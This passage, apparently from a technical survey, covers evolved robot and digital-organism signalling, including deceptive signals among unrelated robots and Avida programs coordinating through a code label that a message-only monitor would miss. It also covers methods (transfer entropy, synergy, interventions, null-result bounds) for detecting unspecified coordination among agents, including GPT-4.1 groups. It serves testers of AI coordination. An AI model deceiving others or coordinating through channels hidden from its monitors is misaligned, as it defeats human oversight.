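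Each population consisted of 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues varied the relatedness of the robots within a colony and the level of selection. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the 200 robots with the highest individual scores became the parents of the next generation. Under colony selection, the parents were all 200 robots from the 20 colonies with the highest average scores. The researchers evolved 20 populations for each of the four combinations and compared them with control populations whose blue lights did not work.

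| Colony | Selection | What evolved | Colony performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Honest signals | Higher |
| Clones | Individual | Honest signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony | Honest signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual | Deceptive signals | Lower |

The meaning of the honest signals varied between populations. Among clones under colony selection, robots in 12 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. A single run of the experiment would have shown only one of these conventions.

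Populations that signalled at the food scored an average of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled at the poison. This is probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when the crowd hides the red light of the food. Yet none of the eight poison-signalling populations switched during the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal would have sent the other robots the wrong way, and changing only the response would have been just as harmful. In the other two honest treatments, robots that signalled poison did so only about a fifth of the time when they detected it, compared with 82% among clones under colony selection. Four populations in those two treatments did switch to signalling food, so a signal used less often was apparently easier to abandon.

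In all 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. Their colonies did significantly worse than colonies without lights. "Deceptive" describes the light's effect on other robots, since a network with 30 weights has no intention to mislead. Surprisingly, robots in 17 of the 20 populations still tended to approach blue light.

### How information leaks

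Floreano and colleagues suggested that the robots had learned to follow blue light before any of them used it to deceive. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this idea in unrelated robots under individual selection. In one experiment, they forced every robot to flash at random half the time, wherever it was.

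The robots flashed at random, but those that found food stayed there, so their light revealed where it was. If six of ten robots are at the food, an average of three lights shine from that small area, while the other four contribute an average of two lights scattered over the rest of the arena. Blue light was significantly stronger near the food in every generation after the second, and after generation 9 the robots approached blue light. This response evolved although no robot was signalling. Biologists call such accidental information a cue, which becomes a signal once evolution shapes it for its effect on others.

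Mitri and colleagues measured the leak from the receiver's side. At each step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quadrants of its view by the amount of blue light and noted the rank of the quadrant that contained the food. If $p_q$ is the share of steps in which the food was in the quadrant ranked $q$, the information in the light is

$$I = \frac{\ln 4 - H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q.$$

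$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant and 1 if its rank is always the same. If the food is in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, $I$ is about 0.12. The index measures how predictable the food's position is, not honesty. A light that always shone in the opposite direction from the food would also score 1, and receivers could find the food by driving away from the light.

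In the main experiment, the flashing could evolve. Robots again began by flashing about half the time everywhere, and the information $I$ rose to about 0.12 by generation 16. The light now drew crowds to the food, so robots that stayed dark there had less competition and left more offspring. $I$ fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison.

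But information never fell to zero, and robots still had a slight tendency to approach blue light at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between flashing and the response to it. When the light is informative, others follow it closely, and a robot that flashes at the food loses a lot of fitness. Once most robots stay dark, the light is less informative, others respond to it less, and an occasional flash barely reduces fitness. Selection is then too weak to remove the mutations that cause flashing. The data support this explanation only modestly. Selection against flashing at the food was stronger when robots responded more to light, but the average correlation was 0.13 and it was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

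Weak selection also left the robots very different from each other. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never flashed near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Testing a handful of robots could therefore give a badly wrong picture of the population.

The researchers also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. Flashing near the food fell by a third, but the information in the light did not change significantly, because the robots had become better foragers and crowded more densely around the food. Crowding can reveal the food even when the robots there flash less often than the others. In an invented example, six robots at the food flash a tenth of the time and the other four flash half the time. The food area then has 0.6 lights on average and the rest of the arena has two, but the food area covers only about 2.4% of the floor, so it has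 about twelve times as much light per square metre.

This helps explain why receivers in the 2007 experiment kept approaching a "deceptive" light. If following it had led them away from food more often than towards it, selection should have favoured robots that avoided it. The robots probably still gained a little by following the light, even though colonies would have done better with no lights.

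According to the 2018 collection of anecdotes, some competing robots kept their lights on after finding food but hid them from the others by driving behind the food. The collection cites a personal communication for this, so there is no published count of how often it happened. Mitri's index would capture this behaviour because it uses what the other robots' cameras detect, whereas a record of how often each robot flashed would miss it.

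### Between strangers and clones

Real groups are rarely all clones or all strangers. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) therefore tested five degrees of relatedness under individual selection, with 100 groups of eight robots and 30 populations at each degree. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group with seven clones and one outsider, 21 of the 28 pairs are clones, so relatedness is 0.75.

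The robots' performance and the reliability of their signals (measured much as before) both rose with relatedness, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.58 respectively. Groups in which one robot in eight was unrelated to the rest (relatedness 0.75) did not perform significantly differently from groups made up entirely of clones. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, which is good evidence that the gains came from signalling. Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than blind ones.

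Flashing frequency was a poor guide to how well a group of robots communicated. Populations that flashed more performed better among clones (a correlation of 0.88) but worse among unrelated robots (−0.49). At the three intermediate degrees of relatedness, flashing frequency had no significant relationship with performance. Signal reliability correlated with performance at above 0.6 in every treatment except the unrelated one. A tester who only counts messages, whether between robots or language-model agents, may not be able to tell helpful communication from harmful.

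### Electing a leader without sending messages

Agents can also coordinate without the channel that the experimenter gave them. Knoester, McKinley and Ofria, in *Using Group Selection to Evolve Leadership in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, evolved Avida programs to choose one of their number as leader. The population consisted of 100 groups of 25 programs, and every program had a random identity number. Programs could send each other messages and store the number of the leader they had chosen. They copied themselves within their group, and every 100 updates (Avida's unit of time) the groups competed for the chance to be copied as a whole. A group's score was

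$$(25L + C)^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of leaders it had elected since the last competition and $C$ is the largest number of programs that currently agreed on one. An election counted once 95% of the group had chosen the same number.

Groups did not need messages to score well. In an early version, programs passed on identity numbers larger than their own, which would eventually spread the largest number through the group. The average best score was still too low for even one election. The researchers then made every program a neighbour of every other and added instructions for reading a neighbour's number and for turning towards a neighbour whose code contained a particular label. The best-scoring group in each run now elected almost three leaders per period on average, and the best group of all elected nine. Most of the messages these groups sent contained no identity number.

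An inspection of the code in the best group showed that a label in the code had replaced the messages. Each program turned until it faced a neighbour with the label, then chose that neighbour as leader. At every election, exactly one of the 25 programs carried the label. The label did no calculation, but it worked as a signal because the other programs responded to it. A monitor that checked only the messages would have missed this, like one that checked only for STEAL in the Z80 soup. Knoester pointed out that this method depends on mutation during the run, so an engineer could not simply install it on a network of real devices.

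When the researchers instead filled every group with clones and rewarded agreement on any member's number, different runs produced different conventions. Of 30 winning programs, six appeared to search for the largest number and five for the smallest. Either convention works as long as everyone shares it, as with signalling at the food or at the poison. A group that had settled on the largest number could not recover if the program holding that number disappeared.

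Knoester, Goldsby and McKinley (2013), in *Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Consensus in Digital Organisms*, studied groups whose members differed genetically, for example because programs migrated between groups or exchanged pieces of code. These differences made consensus harder to evolve, though a surprising number of groups still evolved it.

### Who gains from an honest signal

In all these experiments, useful signals spread when selection rewarded the sender's genome for helping others. Suppose a robot that flashes at the food loses 10 points through crowding, while each of its nine companions gains 5. Under individual selection among unrelated robots, flashing leaves the robot 10 points worse off. Under colony selection, the colony's average rises by 3.5 points, which makes all ten robots more likely to become parents. If the ten are clones, the nine that gain carry the flasher's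 genome, so the habit can spread even under individual selection.

*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes the general principle that a swarm does better at the designer's task the more closely each individual's interest matches the group's welfare. The match can come from shared genes or from a shared score, but a shared score also lets poor foragers reproduce if they belong to a good colony. Without lights, unrelated robots under colony selection performed worst of the four treatments.

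Experimenters can also reward individuals directly for useful messages. In another Avida experiment, 3,600 programs ran faster if they sent the largest identity number available to them, and lost 75% of their speed if they sent a message without a valid number. In one run, 98.3% of messages eventually carried the largest number in the population. However, the penalty made little difference until the researchers also placed offspring next to their parents, so that programs mostly exchanged messages with relatives. One evolved program would not copy itself until it received a number larger than its own, so it depended on its neighbours to reproduce.

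Honest signals could have a basis other than shared genes or shared scores. Floreano and colleagues point out that humans communicate in sophisticated ways with non-relatives, perhaps because they return favours and care about their reputations. The robots in the study could do neither, because they could not recognise one another or remember past encounters. The failure of honest signalling among unrelated robots is therefore only weak evidence that it would fail among agents that can record who misled them.

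## Detecting coordination that nobody specified, and reading a null result

In most of the cases so far, someone found the unexpected behaviour by watching the agents or reading their code, sometimes long after it had evolved. A tester who wants to find such behaviour reliably, and to learn something when none appears, needs a fixed procedure. The experiments above suggest this one:

1. Before any run, write down what the agents should do, which kinds of coordination would be unwanted, and which measurements would reveal them.
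2. Evolve many populations separately, each from its own random starting point, and add control populations whose agents cannot affect each other.
3. Compare every run with the written expectations and with the controls, and flag those that depart from them.
4. Look for the cause by changing one part of a flagged run and repeating it from the same random seed.
5. Change the world, for instance its size or its supply of energy, and evolve new populations to see whether the behaviour returns.

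The written expectations help testers avoid mistaking chance patterns for coordination, since anyone who searches a large set of runs will find something odd. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs. If a test of influence wrongly flags 5% of unconnected pairs, it will flag four or five on average in a group where nobody influences anybody. A tester can search half of the runs for patterns, then check those patterns in the other half.

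The populations also have to be separate. Thousands of programs in one soup share ancestors and compete with each other, so they count as one run.

### Measuring dependence between agents

Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's choice $X$ helps to predict another's choice $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose two agents choose between 0 and 1 in every round. Each chooses 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of rounds. Both choose 1 in 45% of rounds and both choose 0 in another 45%, while each way of disagreeing takes up 5%. If the choices were unrelated, each of the four combinations would take up 25%. The mutual information is therefore

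$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit for agents that always agree.

But these agents may have no contact. Suppose both can see a screen that shows a fair coin toss, and each independently follows it 94.7% of the time. They agree when both follow the screen or both ignore it, which happens with probability $0.947^2 + 0.053^2$, or about 0.90. The mutual information is again 0.53 bits. Once the tester knows what the screen showed, one agent's choice no longer helps to predict the other's, so the remaining information is zero. The agents don't coordinate in the sense used here, because neither one's choice depends on the other's. A tester who hadn't recorded the screen couldn't tell the two situations apart.

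Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it can't show who influences whom. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy for that purpose. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is the extra help that $Y$'s present state gives in predicting $X$'s next state, for someone who already knows $X$'s present state:

$$T_{Y \to X} = \sum p(x_{t+1}, x_t, y_t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t)}{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)}.$$

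*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$, despite its name, is a conditional mutual information, $I(X_{t+1};Y_t \mid X_t)$. Longer histories can replace the single states $X_t$ and $Y_t$.

Suppose $Y$ tosses a fair coin in every round and $X$ copies the previous toss 90% of the time. Their choices within a round are independent, so their mutual information is zero. The transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from $Y$ to $X$ and zero from $X$ to $Y$, which correctly identifies $X$ as the copier.

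A shared cue can still look like influence between agents. If $Y$ follows the screen at once and $X$ follows it a round later, the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is positive although neither affects the other. Schreiber's remedy is to condition on the common cause, which works only if the tester has recorded it. In his data from a sleeping patient, heart rate predicted breathing better than breathing predicted heart rate over a wide range of scales, but he cautioned that both might be responding to something else.

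### When influence depends on a combination

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives examples in which transfer entropy fails even with perfect data. In one, two agents toss fair coins each round, and a third acts only if exactly one coin came up heads in the previous round. The transfer entropy from either agent to the third is zero, although the two tosses together determine its action. In another, an agent's next state is 1 only if exactly one of two previous states, its own and another agent's, was 1. The transfer entropy from the other agent is one bit, which attributes all the influence to that agent, although neither previous state alone helps predict the next one.

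This matters for cellular automata. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) derives a version of the measure for single events, which researchers have applied to these automata. According to *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013), this version gave the first quantitative evidence that particles do most of the information transfer in them. James and colleagues list work on cellular automata among the studies that should be re-examined.

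Evolved systems are good for measuring how often the errors occur, because the researcher can read the wiring. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) evolved small networks of logic gates to detect motion or locate a sound. Of 100 populations per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound locator. The researchers then recorded all the neurons at work, calculated the transfer entropy between every pair, and compared the results with the links they had worked out from the circuits.

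| | Motion detection | Sound location |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct links per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

The false links outnumber the correct ones because most pairs of neurons have no link, so even a low error rate produces many false links. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted any value above zero as a link, and a stricter threshold would remove some false links along with some real ones. Their recordings were complete, free of noise, and covered every possible input, so someone observing a few agents in a larger system should expect less accurate results.

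### Synergy

In the example with three agents, the information lies only in the combination of the two coin tosses. Information of this kind is called synergy, and partial information decomposition is a way of separating it from the rest. The information that two sources carry about a target splits into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information (Red) is available from either of two sources, unique information (Un) from only one, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

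The data supply three quantities, the information in each source alone and in both together, but the equation has four unknowns. The researcher has to define one of them, usually redundancy, and the choice can change the answer considerably, so a synergy figure means little without the definition used. Suppose an agent acts only if two others, who each toss a fair coin, both get heads. The two tosses together carry 0.81 bits about its action, and each alone carries 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. If we instead assume that unrelated coins cannot share any information, redundancy is zero and synergy is 0.19 bits. A third method, which Riedl and Rosas work through for this case, gives a synergy of 0.31 bits.

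The number of parts also grows extremely fast as sources are added. A full decomposition is infeasible for six or more sources, so studies of larger groups examine pairs or triples, or use a summary.

### A test on groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten agents built on GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of the guesses must match a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are in the group.

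The game is hard for agents that think alike. If all ten guess 12, the sum is 120, and if all ten guess 13, it is 130. They can reach a target of 127 if seven settle on 13 and three on 12, but nobody assigns these roles, and identical agents swing between sums that are too high and too low.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contains the rules and advice to search by halving the range. The persona prompt adds an invented character for each agent. The third prompt keeps the characters and adds an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Under the third prompt, Riedl therefore requested coordination and left only its form open.

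One of his tests looks at every pair of agents and measures the synergy in their present guesses about their next ones. The group's score is the median over its 45 pairs. Another compares the group with the sum of its members:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V$ is the error in the group's sum and $X_k$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate predictions added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information again for every agent that has it. If the error predicts itself with 1 bit and all ten agents carry the same 0.2 bits, the score is $1 - 2 = -1$, whatever synergy there may be.

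Each group plays so few rounds that chance patterns can look like synergy. Riedl therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled data. He exchanged guesses between agents to destroy stable roles, or reordered the rounds to break links over time.

Pairwise synergy was significant in 32% of groups, well above the 5% expected by chance. The whole-group test is less convincing, since only about 3.5% of groups passed it individually. When Riedl combined the groups' p-values, the result was extremely small. But with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, 3.3% of groups passed and the combined p-value was 1. The combined result must therefore depend on how the p-values are spread, perhaps on a few very small ones. The typical score after correction for chance provides separate evidence, since it was above zero for GPT-4.1 under all three prompts.

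It is harder to say which prompt produces synergy. When Riedl sorted guesses into three size classes instead of two, the answer depended on what he removed from the data first. These are the p-values for pairwise synergy:

| Removed from the data | Plain | Persona | Persona and complementing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of simulated agents that search alone | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

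The two rows support opposite conclusions. Riedl prefers the second, because it removes what agents would do if each simply followed the feedback, and he attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That is reasonable, but someone who had planned only the first analysis would have reported the opposite conclusion. As a check, he also used the "smaller of the two" definition of redundancy, which he describes as cautious about synergy. The equations imply the reverse, because when the three measured quantities are fixed, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. This doesn't invalidate the check, because he applied the same definition to the shuffled data.

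The prompts differed most clearly in groups of three agents. The agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error under the third prompt ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$) but not under the other two. The best pair in each trio predicted it about as well as all three agents, so the third prompt mostly produced alignment between pairs.

Despite these differences, the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between prompts. A tester who looked only at the score would have seen three similar systems. These results all come from one game, and Riedl warns that groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure.

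### Tests that change something

Riedl and Rosas caution that synergy in recorded behaviour does not justify a causal claim. For that, the tester has to intervene.

**Cutting a channel** is the most direct test, as when Floreano and colleagues disabled their robots' lights. With messages, it helps to try both blocking them and replacing each one with a message from another round, which removes only the link between content and situation. If blocking messages lowers performance but replacing them doesn't, the agents needed to receive some message but didn't need its content.

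The tester should compare runs round by round, using the same random seed. Suppose the tester fixes one coin at tails for the agent that acts only if exactly one of two coins comes up heads. The agent still acts half the time, so its average behaviour looks the same. But in half of the rounds its action differs from the original run, which reveals the influence that transfer entropy missed.

**Swapping partners** means moving an agent into a group from another run. If it does as well there as it did before, its behaviour does not depend on its particular partners. If it does badly, it probably relied on a local convention. For example, a robot that lights up at food would do badly among robots that light up at poison.

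**Removing instructions** shows which parts of an agent produce the behaviour. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami deleted the logic gates in their circuits one at a time. The motion detectors had 7.9 gates on average, of which 5.2 were essential. A gate whose removal changes nothing may be useless, or it may have a backup that does the same job, so a careful tester also removes gates in pairs. With a language-model agent, the tester can delete a sentence from the prompt instead. Riedl, for example, compared prompts with and without the request to complement others.

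**Seeding a rare type** means adding a few individuals to an established population to see whether they spread, as Jha and colleagues did with stealing programs. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon used this method on Geb, a virtual world where up to 400 organisms with neural networks move, mate and kill each other. In one run, the whole population had stopped reproducing and moving forward, and only turned and tried to kill. This looked like a stable outcome of evolution, but when Channon added a few organisms from other runs, they quickly displaced the old population. He concluded that a freak mutation had taken over because the world was too small to hold more than one or two species.

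**Tracing lineages** requires a record of every agent's parents, like the one that allowed Ofria to control the growth of his Avida organisms. The record shows whether a behaviour arose once, in a common ancestor, or several times. Repeated origins are better evidence than a single origin that the world favours the behaviour.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

All of these tests start from a suspicion. Evolutionary activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed, can help to produce one, because they show which parts of a population's genomes selection is keeping. The researcher chooses a kind of component, such as a gene, and counts how long each has been in use. The activity $a_i(t)$ is the number of time steps so far in which component $i$ existed, or zero if it has since disappeared. New activity averages over components that have lasted long enough to matter but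 are not yet among the oldest:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\,a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t),$$

where $D(t)$ is the number of components present.

The lower limit $a_0$ comes from a "shadow" run. Each birth or death in the real run is matched by one in the shadow, but the parents and the organisms that die are chosen at random, so components can last there only by luck. Bedau and Packard's test classifies evolution as unbounded if new activity stays positive while total activity keeps growing.

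Channon ran Geb 20 times. A typical run lasted six million time steps, included more than 580 million births, and passed the test. He describes Geb as the first artificial system to pass it. Three runs were atypical, two because the population almost died out and one because of the killers described above.

Channon then looked for faults in the test and found two. One is that the shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to match. After millions of steps, the real population consists of closely related, useful components, so a mutation there is more likely to produce another useful component than a mutation in the shadow is, and the comparison is no longer fair. He proposed resetting the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals.

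The other fault is that the test uses a mean. If a world holds 50 components and one survives forever, the mean activity grows without limit even if nothing else lasts. The median avoids this. When Channon calculated the median relative to the shadow, it appeared bounded, which would mean that Geb fails. He didn't trust that result either, because it relied on the same drifting shadow. In a later paper, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, he reports that Geb passed a revised version of the test. Stout and Spector had meanwhile tried and failed to make deliberately unlifelike systems pass it.

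The choice of component also causes problems. If a mutation changes a gene without changing what it does, the count restarts from zero, so a useful gene can look like a series of short-lived ones.

Even a sound activity statistic only gives the tester a shortlist of components to remove. It does not show what a component does or whether it involves other agents. It would also fail to detect a by-product that is not yet useful, like the early checkerboard in the density-classification runs, because selection does not preserve such by-products.

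### What a null result rules out

Suppose that a tester has done all this in 100 independent runs and the behaviour has not appeared. If it arises with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of missing it in all $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 runs, the bound is just under 3%. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs is far below that bound and has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

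| Runs without an event | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Published experiments often have few runs. Knoester and colleagues evolved about 30 populations per treatment for their automata with memory, but a behaviour absent from all 30 could still occur in almost one run in ten. Bejjani and colleagues had only four populations for each size of beach. A behaviour with a true rate of 53% could plausibly be absent from all four, so the absence of mining without a compass in the smaller worlds is very weak evidence that such mining needs a large world. Particle rules appeared in only 3% of the density-classification runs, so if Mitchell and colleagues had stopped after 20 runs, they would have had about a 54% chance of seeing none.

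The formula assumes that the tester would notice the behaviour whenever it occurred. If the detector catches only 70% of cases, the bound for 100 runs rises from 3% to about 4.2%. A tester can estimate the detection rate by planting known cases and counting how many the detector finds. Riedl and Rosas recommend a similar check for synergy measures, which should first give the right answers on simple logic gates.

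An agent that is stuck can also produce a null result. In Riedl's game, agents built on the reasoning model Qwen3 looped endlessly when the feedback seemed to contradict their own search, until he told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Even then, looking at Qwen3 agents in trios did not help predict the group's error, and Riedl suspects the same confusion was the cause. This null result is therefore weak evidence that such agents would fail to align in a game they could follow.

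The length of the runs matters as well as their number. In Tierra, for example, the move to large genomes came late. If each of 100 runs lasts 100 million instructions, the 3% bound applies only to changes that occur within the first 100 million instructions.

More runs don't extend the bound to untested conditions. A thousand soups with evenly spread energy would have given Jha and colleagues no information about uneven energy. The tester has to choose which conditions to vary, and no formula can quantify the ones nobody thought of.

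### Use in pre-release assessment

None of the studies in this section was done to decide whether to release a product. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami were checking a tool that neuroscientists use, and Channon was studying open-ended evolution. Riedl's work is the closest to an assessment of AI agents, but his agents were not evolved, and his models were already publicly available. The one connection to a government body is that Rosas has received support from the UK AI Security Institute. That support does not show that the institute uses synergy measures or evolved populations when it assesses a model.

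## Evolution compared with gradient training

Most of the behaviour described so far came from mutation and selection, but developers train language models and most other learned agents with gradients. Findings from evolutionary testbeds should carry over to these agents if the objective and environment alone determine which behaviours appear. If the search method also matters, a testbed may produce behaviour that gradient training never would, and miss behaviour that gradient training would produce.

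### Estimating a gradient from trials

Gradient training calculates how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, which requires access to the network's internal calculations. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, estimate the same thing from scores alone. Suppose that a model has a single weight $x$ and its score is $F(x) = -(x-3)^2$, so the best weight is 3. At $x = 0$, a trial with 0.1 added scores −8.41 and a trial with 0.1 subtracted scores −9.61. The estimated slope is

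$$\frac{-8.41 - (-9.61)}{0.2} = 6.$$

Calculus gives the same answer, since the gradient $-2(x-3)$ is 6 at $x = 0$. The model should therefore increase $x$.

Real models have many weights, so each trial changes all of them at random. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard estimate as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

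Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. $R_i$ is the score of the trial model with weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$. The example above is the case $N = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, with $\epsilon$ equal to 1 and −1. The method moves the model's weights in the direction of $\hat g$ and discards the trial models. The trial models never share a world or leave descendants, so nothing like Tierra's parasites could develop among them.

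In a large model, each estimate is mostly noise. If the score is roughly linear near the current weights, the useful part of an estimate from 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion weights is about $\sqrt{30/(1.5\times10^9)}$, or 1/7,000, of the estimate's length. The rest of the estimate is random and partly cancels over many updates.

Generating a separate random change for every weight also uses a lot of computing resources. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds each weight matrix's change by multiplying two thin random matrices. In the simplest version, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that this adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at that width, again assuming that the score is locally linear. On quadratic scores like the one above, the method still gives the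 exact gradient on average.

### When mutation behaves like gradient descent

Evolution strategies are designed to estimate a gradient. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved something similar for a simpler procedure that is not designed to estimate one. The procedure starts with one network and a loss $U$, a score for which lower is better. Each step adds a small random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. If the loss does not rise, the mutated network is kept. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, the mutated network is kept with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stricter selection.

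In the limit of small mutations, the average change per step is

$$-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U,$$

which is gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. The single-weight example shows why. Let $U = (x-3)^2$, start at $x = 0$, and let each mutation add or subtract 0.1 with equal probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the procedure always keeps the step towards 3. The step away raises the loss from 9 to 9.61, and the procedure keeps it about 94% of the time. The small difference between 100% and 94% moves the weight by just under 0.003 per step on average. The formula gives $0.0005 \times 6 = 0.003$.

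If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with 90 weights and a deep one with 7,489 weights, both learning to reproduce a sine curve. For the deep network, the weights averaged over 100 separate runs were almost the same as those gradient descent produced.

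Individual runs scattered around the gradient-descent result, and in a further experiment with a less strict rule they bore little resemblance to it. This matters for testing because testers look at individual runs. If 3% of runs develop a behaviour, as with the particle rules in density classification, the averaged weights may show no trace of it.

Most of the earlier testbeds also don't meet the proof's conditions. The proof applies only to weights that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas flipping one entry in a rule table or replacing one instruction in a Tierra program is a discrete change. Even the signalling robots had only eight bits per weight, so with ordinary binary coding one flipped bit could move a weight across half its range. The proof does not cover crossover or changes to the network's structure either.

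Whitelam and colleagues' result assumes that the loss depends only on the network's own weights, and this is the condition that matters most for coordination. In the signalling experiments, a robot's score also depended on nine other robots, whose ancestors had evolved alongside its own. The Whitelam result is good evidence that one network on a fixed task can learn much the same thing through evolution or gradient training, but not that a population of interacting agents will.

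### Solutions that survive perturbation

Evolution strategies don't climb exactly the same score as ordinary gradient training. Because they score randomly changed copies, they improve the average score of the model's neighbourhood,

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)].$$

For the quadratic example, this average is $F(x) - \sigma^2$, which has the same slope as $F(x)$ everywhere, so averaging doesn't affect the search. On a jagged score, the effect can be large. Suppose one solution scores 10 but only a tenth of its perturbed copies keep that score, while another scores 6 and 95% of its copies do. If all the other copies score zero, the averages are 1 and 5.7. An evolution strategy therefore favors the second solution, while gradient training that has reached the first stays there.

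*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights in two ways, with an evolution strategy and with a conventional estimate of the gradient at a single point. The network trained with the evolution strategy withstood random changes to its weights better. In genetic programming, a related pressure led programs to fill up with useless code that shielded them from mutation.

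Favoring sturdy solutions can mean favoring unintended ones. A tall tower that exploits a loophole by falling over will still fall over if it is a little taller or thinner, while a walking gait that depends on exact timing may stop working after a small change.

### The shared bias towards simple solutions

Evolution and gradient training also share a bias toward simple behaviours. Behaviours that many genomes produce tend to evolve first, and more genomes tend to produce simple behaviours because these constrain fewer parts of the genome. If genomes have 30 bits, $2^{20}$ of them produce a behaviour that requires particular values at 10 bits, while $2^{10}$, about a thousandth as many, produce one that requires particular values at 20.

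Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argued in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that this happens in biology. Protein complexes and RNA structures are simpler and more symmetrical than expected if every possible form were equally likely. Their explanation is that more genomes encode the simple forms.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2019) sampled random weights for neural networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions of this kind, as many as there are rule tables for density classification. Simple functions appeared vastly more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Mingard and colleagues later compared random weights with trained ones. They found that gradient training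 reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does when only the samples that fit the training data are kept.

So a tester has some reason to expect shortcuts from both evolution and gradient training. Predicting which shortcut will appear is harder, because what counts as simple differs between rule tables, program trees and neural networks. Selection can also overcome the bias toward simplicity, as it did in Wolfram's models, where the longest-lived patterns were elaborate.

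### Fine-tuning language models by evolution

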